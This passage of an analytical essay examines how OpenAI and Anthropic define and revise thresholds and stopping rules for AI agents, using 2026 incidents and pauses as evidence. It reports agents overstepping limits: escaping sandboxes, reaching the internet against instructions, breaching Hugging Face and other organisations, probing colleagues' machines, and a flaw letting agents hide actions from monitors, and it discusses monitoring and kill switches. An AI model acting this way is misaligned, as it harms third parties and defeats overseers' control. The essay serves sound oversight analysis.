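OpenAI's cyber threshold is a better test of the developers' reply, because it concerns something agents do. A model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also at Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

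On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at this level. It had reached that view the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI took these steps without waiting to be sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

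It made the designation on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious ones that had become public more recently, all in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.

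Experts also tested Astra on well-defended software. It built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI had to use judgement to get from this evidence to the designation. The definition requires flaws of all severity levels in "many" systems, and the published examples cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI wrote that the results taken together had led it to conclude that Astra was Critical. It deserves credit for not arguing that two kinds of software are not many, but the wording would let a company that wanted to avoid the designation argue exactly that.

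In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

To address the first danger, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide a further check, and accounts that look risky get a stricter version of the model's rules. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and to extend that access later to people who defend computer systems.

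For the second danger, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It gave Astra and the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks with tempting targets planted nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, attacked those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's commands, and Astra did not try to get around the reviewer.

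AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September, two days after the designation and less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's training and release in the meantime. But the public learned on the same day that the model was Critical and that OpenAI considered it safe enough to sell, so outsiders had little chance to examine the evidence before the decision.

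They also had no pass mark. A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals in that test. The other layers may well have caught most of those, but OpenAI did not say whether 85% would have kept Astra off the market, or how many attempts could get past all the layers together. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

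The results on unauthorised actions call for similar caution. They come from OpenAI's own simulations, and the company noted that they describe behaviour under test conditions. A model that behaves well in these simulations may be less prone to unauthorised actions, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's decision to keep monitors running after release makes sense in either case.

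Even so, the Astra case answers part of the complaint. A capability crossed a published threshold, development slowed, and the safeguards that followed covered an agent's own conduct as well as misuse by criminals. Someone reading the framework in 2025 could have predicted that much.

### What the thresholds leave out

If an attacker made the agent that pays invoices for 10,000 small firms pay forged ones, and took $20,000 from each firm, the total loss would be $200 million. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft would have to be about a thousand times larger to meet the economic threshold.

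Anthropic sets its threshold at least as high, at harms such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems. The company writes that its usage rules and its research on social effects deal with other risks. That scope is reasonable for a policy on catastrophes, but it means a developer can't use the policy to decide when an agent's ordinary mistakes have become too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn.

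The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a partial exception. Anthropic describes its thresholds as "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one is based on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. Those are the right criteria for agents, but the threshold applies only to sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic's unilateral commitment is to describe its systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its regular risk reports, along with its estimate of the overall risk.

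Anthropic's first framework had a threshold that applied more directly to agents. It covered the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, which roughly means making copies of itself and continuing to operate without people. Crossing it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed level 3 safeguards. Anthropic released computer use one week later. The reason is plausible and the timing may well be a coincidence, but the change meant that a more capable agent would lead to another assessment instead of automatically stronger safeguards.

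The frameworks also rely mostly on capability thresholds and hardly at all on failure triggers, which is a weakness when a developer misjudges what its model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated the model. A capability threshold gives no protection in that situation, while a rule triggered by an escape would have worked regardless of the estimate, though only after the first escape.

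OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training that produces agents, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and takes about 20% more computing power. This requirement is specific, but it only obliges OpenAI to watch, and whether it applies still depends on an estimate of how capable the model is.

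### Safeguards or a stop

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually responds by adding a safeguard, and stops if the safeguard isn't ready. This order is reasonable because people gain nothing from a halt if they could have the model's benefits with working protection. A company that had to withdraw a product at every threshold would also have a strong motive to find that no threshold had been crossed.

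It does change the argument, though, because the developer is now relying on its safeguards, as with ChatGPT agent, and no longer on its models being weak. It therefore needs a standard for how good those safeguards must be. If the company sets that standard after seeing the results, the threat of a stop has little force.

Earlier versions came closer to an outright stop. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework, it credited its practical experience with iterative deployment for improving its safety work. Under that version, OpenAI could not further develop a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version calls for a halt to development at Critical only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards that such a model needs. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls, continued smaller-scale work under them and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four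 days before it announced the designation.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, was the more complete of the two. Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if the level 3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had shown that nothing stronger was necessary. If a model needed the safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it would use interim measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one until it could meet the standard.

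That is a real stopping condition, because it specifies an action and a way to reverse it. Anthropic never had to use the last step, because its safeguards were ready when they were needed. The rule may be part of the reason. Anthropic's own assessment is that the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, because staff had to treat them as requirements for launching a model.

### Revisions near the line

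A company that writes its own rules can change them, and it is most likely to notice their faults when the rules are about to apply. Some of the changes below look like honest corrections, but an outsider would struggle to tell a correction from an attempt to avoid a rule, so the stated reasons and the dates both matter.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below, so it would define level 4 before it had a level 3 model. It dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated level 3. It said the promise would add needless complexity because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

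The point about levels is fair, since a model might be expert in biology and poor at research. But the old promise forced Anthropic to write the next rule before it had a commercial interest in the answer. If Anthropic instead reconsiders the list at each upgrade, it will be writing the list with a finished model waiting to be released.

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation. It narrowed the level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the biological threat came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick for defeating the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft. This reasoning may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier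 to meet shortly before Anthropic had to meet it.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It clarified the new definition in April and revised it in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

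Some revisions loosened the frameworks, but one in April 2026 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's 2025 framework provides in advance for weaker rules. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, from the news site AINews, highlighted this clause at the time. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

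Those conditions make the clause better than a private exception, since the public would at least hear about it. The clause still fits oddly with the low-stakes argument. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's agents any safer, and it may make their failures more harmful, because the world is already dealing with the rival's failures.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, that commitment has depended on what other companies do. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong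 argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

If Anthropic has such a model and a careless rival is a month behind, neither situation applies, and Anthropic has not promised to wait.

Its main reason is that risk depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gave further reasons in the post that accompanied the change. After testing, it was still unsure whether models had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the higher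 safeguards alone, and Anthropic preferred to say so before it reached those levels rather than define them in a way that made compliance easy.

The last reason is a good one, because a promise that a company can't keep offers little protection. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so it gave up a firm commitment because of a forecast. A narrower revision could have kept the old pledge and specified what evidence about rivals would release Anthropic from it.

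The frameworks score much higher than the launch statements on the six parts of a stopping condition. "Partly" means the same as before.

| Rule | What to measure | Value | Who decides | Action | Time allowed | Restart criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: no deployment without level 3 safeguards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards for Critical cyber ability | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
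| Anthropic, July 2026: delay for models that automate AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

The first two rules get partial credit for time because the company can't release a new model until its safeguards are ready, but there is no deadline for deciding about a model already in use. The third rule has the most definite value, a doubling in the speed of progress. It loses marks for action because the delay depends on competitors, and for its restart criterion because Anthropic may resume when it loses its lead, which is unrelated to the model's safety.

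Critics have treated the 2026 change as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes the abandoned commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. Defenders can answer that binding one company was never the only purpose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's earlier hope that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if governments wanted to act, and would be the best available option if they didn't. Neither outcome required an unbreakable promise. This is a reasonable defence of having frameworks, but it means accepting that they may not stop any developer.

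Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Its chief executive went a little further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained how the company would find out that it was wrong. The promised action is clear, but it depends on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, and Amodei did not name a test result or an accident that should lead them to do so.

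## What did developers do when their agents failed in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026 after their agents did things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to restrict work on Astra in August. The companies had published no rule for most of the other pauses, so in those cases they relied on their own judgement.

### The long-running model

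The earliest pause was of the long-running model that only OpenAI's staff could use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the slight harm, because other participants in the same programming contest had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

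OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff after incidents of this kind. It did not say when the pause began or who ordered it. The company told the public about the failures on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, so outsiders had no chance to ask for a pause or question the decision to end it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. These may well be minor on a research computer, but OpenAI did not define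 low severity, so readers can't tell how bad a missed action would have had to be to keep the model offline.

### The Hugging Face breach

On the day that account came out, OpenAI's investigators connected the company's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a very hard hacking test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. They reached the internet, which they were not supposed to do, and broke into other companies' systems while looking for ways to pass.

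The weeks before the Hugging Face breach are the clearest example of where a written stopping rule might have made a difference. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or see how much the agents were communicating. Their teams fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

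If OpenAI had had a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a run, it would have applied more than six weeks before the breach. A restart criterion, such as a supervised trial in which no agent got out, might also have helped in July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes this line and finds "could" too weak. I think the commentary is right, although hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. A written trigger is useful because the team that sees the first sign can act on it without understanding its full significance.

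Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it began shutting down runs of the hacking test on 19 July. The next day it turned off a service that its training relied on, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type separately before letting it resume. It quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage.

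OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after it had ended. OpenAI has not given exact dates, but its later figures point to late July and early August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

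OpenAI also restricted Astra during this period. On 7 August, it paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, when it could no longer rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the slowdown. Of all the halts in 2026, this one has the clearest link to a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance. It was also the only one prompted by a model's capabilities rather than by something a model had done.

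Because the two episodes ran together, it is hard to say what caused the two-week pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presented the pause as a step the company took after the incident to honour its commitment to slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable. Both accounts can be true, but if outsiders can't tell which observation led to this pause, they can't predict what would lead to another.

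### What the summer pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research, but it did not give a total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power alone for investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that teams could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

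According to OpenAI's own figures, reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, when the company shut down the service that training depended on. After the Astra restrictions of 7 August, however, total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

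Restricting one model slowed work on that model, but researchers mostly moved their computing power to others. This may be safe if the other models are weaker and better understood. It also means a company can truthfully announce a pause while doing about as much training as before. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the numbers that show this.

The summer pauses also did not affect the agents that customers were using. Work on customer-facing products continued, and OpenAI said tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If that is correct, there was little reason to withdraw those products. But this is the company's own finding about safeguards that were not applied to the agents involved in the incident.

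### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next halt came closer to following a rule. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access during a search task that was supposed to be offline, and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the paused work had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had proved false. OpenAI would resume the work once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses).

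A safety case can work as a stopping condition if someone writes down what must be true for the work to be safe, and the work stops when that turns out to be false. OpenAI hadn't published its assumption beforehand, but it named its two restart conditions during the halt, so people could later compare them with what it did.

OpenAI says it met both. In its tests, teams of agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses and resumed work on 1 October. It added that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is a weaker assurance than saying no route exists, which no tester could honestly promise.

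The 11 days cover the time from the incident to the restart. The wider halt was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. Reports also differ about the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to a different set of failures in its headline, and counted it as the company's second in three months.

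OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Their findings are a reason to want an outside test of the October restart, which the review did not cover.

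### A model held back, and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

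This decision is the most relevant to the low-stakes argument because it kept a new agent away from customers. The Preparedness Framework may have required the decision, since a model at Critical needs adequate safeguards before release. But OpenAI has never published a figure for how often a model may exceed its scope, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or when it will be good enough to release.

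On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency's 2026 article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests. Some were attempts to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

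In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.) Anthropic's framework promises delays only for models that automate AI research, so these steps were voluntary.

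### Stopping without a rule

In every case the company that ran the model decided whether to stop, so the table has no column for that.

| Case | What went wrong | What stopped | How long | Trigger published beforehand? | Needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | It acted outside its limits | Staff access | No dates given | No | Better results on replayed cases |
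| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | Agents broke into other companies' systems | Research jobs with code or internet tools; RL on models meant for release; the largest RL run | Two weeks for RL; until 28 August for the largest run | No | Stronger isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's Astra, 7 August | Nothing yet; tests suggested a Critical ability | Work below the new security standard | Varied by job | Yes | Meeting the new standard |
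| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | That run, then training and tool use for the top models | Until 1 October | No | Closing the gap, more red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its scope | Public release | Still held back on 18 November | Partly | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into three organisations | External cyber evaluations, riskier RL environments | Several weeks | No | Unclear |

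Developers did stop, despite the lack of published rules. OpenAI gave up training time on its most advanced models in the middle of a commercial race, and in Astra's case it acted on a suspicion. These cases are evidence against the view that a company will always find a reason to carry on.

Some critics accept that the pauses were real but think they are too small to matter. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wants governments to stop all development of such systems, which raises a much broader question than the low-stakes argument has to settle.

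The bigger difficulty for that argument is that the companies themselves decided what triggered a pause, how long it lasted and when to restart, and they decided differently each time. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission on several occasions. After the long-running model did so, among other failures, OpenAI withdrew staff access to it. In May one team noticed other agents doing it, and training continued. In early July the company repaired a service and resumed the tests within days. In September an agent put some questions to a chatbot, and OpenAI halted its most capable models. The September failure did little harm, yet it got a far broader response than the ones in May and early July. OpenAI had probably learned from July, and its September response was the best one. But it is not obliged to respond the same way next time, when a launch may be closer or different people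 may be in charge.

Sam Altman described the policy in a post on X in August, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He added that the company would act alone until the whole field agreed on standards.

Judging by the record, Altman has a fair case. OpenAI had allowed for a change of course in its posts of 2023 and 2025, and in August it acted without waiting for its rivals, which is more than Anthropic's current framework promises. But his case rests on what OpenAI "felt". If OpenAI had kept training all summer, he could have said with equal honesty that it had not felt that capabilities were ahead, and nobody could have shown otherwise. A feeling also depends on what the person knows. The leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July knew that something was wrong, but they didn't know about the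 message board that an internal team had noticed in late May, so they had less reason to feel how serious it was.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also published a rule for future failures in the August announcement that described the pause. Its monitors check a model's actions and any reasoning they can read. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they send a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

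The rule puts the burden of proof where Brundage wanted it, since staff can stop a run when they are in doubt, without first showing that something dangerous is happening. OpenAI also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so a suspicious run should stop within about an hour. In July, by contrast, the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for days.

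OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying records of the July incident. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because the company already knows what to look for.

In the September incident, the monitors worked as intended. They flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But an automatic cut-off did not activate, and NDTV Profit reports that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied, OpenAI missed it by two hours, a month after announcing it. The limit covers only the highest-priority alerts, and this one may have been given a lower priority, although an agent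 reaching the live internet looks like the kind of event the limit was written for.

OpenAI then made stopping easier. In November it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that each research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. The reasoning from September would then become routine, provided the safety cases list their assumptions and someone checks them.

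The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor gives the order, so Control Room shortens the stop itself but not the time spent deciding on it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used the system and how many of those stops were false alarms. The figures on use and false alarms would help show whether staff pause when they are in doubt.

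### The November reviews

On 18 November OpenAI described the safety reviews a model must pass between research and release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards together, and asks whether the safeguards are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. Considering access improves on thresholds based only on ability.

OpenAI also now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. An outsider with access to the records could check this firm limit without having to interpret "sufficient".

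The reviews are looser. OpenAI did not say what result would fail a model. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. The review gives someone inside the company a chance to object, but the public can't tell who has to agree before a model moves up.

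The August rule is better on the time allowed, one of the six parts of a stopping condition, than anything in the launch statements or the frameworks.

| Rule | What to measure | Value | Who decides | Action | Time allowed | Restart criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule, August | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, November | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

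The 30-minute rule gets partial credit for its value because OpenAI has not published what makes a violation "likely" or a boundary "critical". It gets no credit for a restart criterion because there is no stated test for resuming a paused run. The reviews get partial credit for time because a model can't move up until it has passed. They also get partial credit for restarting because a model that was held back can proceed once its protections are sufficient, though what counts as sufficient depends on the case.

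The 30-minute rule governs a single run or test, the reviews govern one model's progress towards release, and neither covers the spread of agents through the economy. When OpenAI published the 30-minute rule, it applied to tool-using training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all tool use by Astra. For agents that customers already use, OpenAI has monitors on Astra that can stop a single task. ChatGPT may then ask the user to check what the agent was doing before the task continues.

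The agent that pays invoices for 10,000 firms would have passed its review before launch. If it began paying forged invoices six months later, a monitor might stop some of the payments, and OpenAI could take the whole product down, since it already has systems for withdrawing a model from public use. But neither rule sets the number of forged payments that should lead OpenAI to do so, or bars it from signing up another 10,000 firms in the meantime.

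Outsiders might not hear about the forged payments either. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard yet for reporting misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would struggle to enforce a failure trigger if the company can decide which failures to report. In a September policy document, OpenAI listed "determining when and how development should slow or stop" among the questions on which it wanted countries to work out a common approach.

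## Can evidence count against the argument?

After OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox in 2026, OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The company could have drawn the same conclusion if the model had behaved well. A policy that gains support from either result looks immune to evidence, and philosophers of science have long objected to theories like that.

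### Theories that survive everything

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have found that it was wrong. Alfred Adler's psychology did not meet it. In Popper's example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper objected that such a theory can't be used to predict what people will do, because it fits any behavior.

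If supporters of releasing agents early take a year without serious incidents as evidence that the stakes are low, and a serious incident as evidence that there is much to learn, then neither outcome can count against their argument.

Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought that scientists were more forgiving of failed predictions in practice. They protect a core of ideas, and when a prediction fails they change some assumption around it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers in the 1840s kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Lakatos judged such adjustments by whether they predicted something new that turned out to be true, and he thought a research programme was in trouble when its adjustments only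 ever explained away the last failure.

On this view, a developer may respond to an agent's escape by changing the tests rather than giving up iterative deployment. But the revised approach should commit the developer to a prediction about what will happen next.

If an agent makes a mistake that does serious harm, that counts against the hypothesis that agents' mistakes do little harm at present. It can't refute the policy of releasing agents in stages, because a policy is neither true nor false. Evidence can only make a policy unreasonable. For example, if a shop accepts returns without a receipt and someone brings back a stolen coat, that doesn't refute the shop's policy. The policy becomes a bad one when fraud costs more than the goodwill is worth, and the owner will know that only if she keeps track of both.

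People can therefore keep supporting iterative deployment after an incident without being dogmatic. An incident can more easily undermine the low-stakes argument, because that argument justifies the policy with the hypothesis that the stakes are low with present models.

### OpenAI's reading of its own failure

OpenAI's reading of July 2026 is largely right about the method. The model spent an hour looking for the weakness that let it post on a public site, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, and limited use under monitoring exposed it. People who had only seen models give up were unlikely to write a test for such persistence.

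OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and it trained this model to remember them better. It reports that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. The improvement might not have carried over to use, so this is a healthy adjustment in Lakatos's terms, though OpenAI published no figures for it.

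The episode supports the premise that real use reveals failures that tests miss, but it also weighs against the premise that mistakes do little harm. A model that spends an hour looking for a way out can do more damage than one that stops. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks, but it did not ask whether that had already changed the case for releasing them.

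The episode could have produced evidence against iterative deployment. Customers might have discovered the failures first, or the new safeguards might have caught no more in the replayed cases than the old ones did. Neither happened, so the episode does support small, monitored trials. The support would be stronger if OpenAI had said beforehand which results would count against such trials.

A few years earlier, OpenAI had drawn a lesson from the opposite outcome, when it held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse and the harm did not arrive. Nolan read OpenAI's March 2025 post as essentially a concession that its critics had been right and its worries overblown. So the company took the absence of harm as a reason to be less cautious about release, and later took a failure as support for releasing in stages. Each inference is defensible by itself, but together they fit Popper's complaint unless the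 company can say how much each outcome should change its view.

### How far should each outcome move a belief?

Bayes' rule determines whether evidence counts against the argument. The updated probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose someone is 80% confident that the stakes are low. Suppose also that the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 10% if the stakes are low and 50% if they are high. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

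| Outcome | Calculation | Confidence that the stakes are low |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 | 0.44 |
| No incident | (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 ÷ 0.82 | 0.88 |

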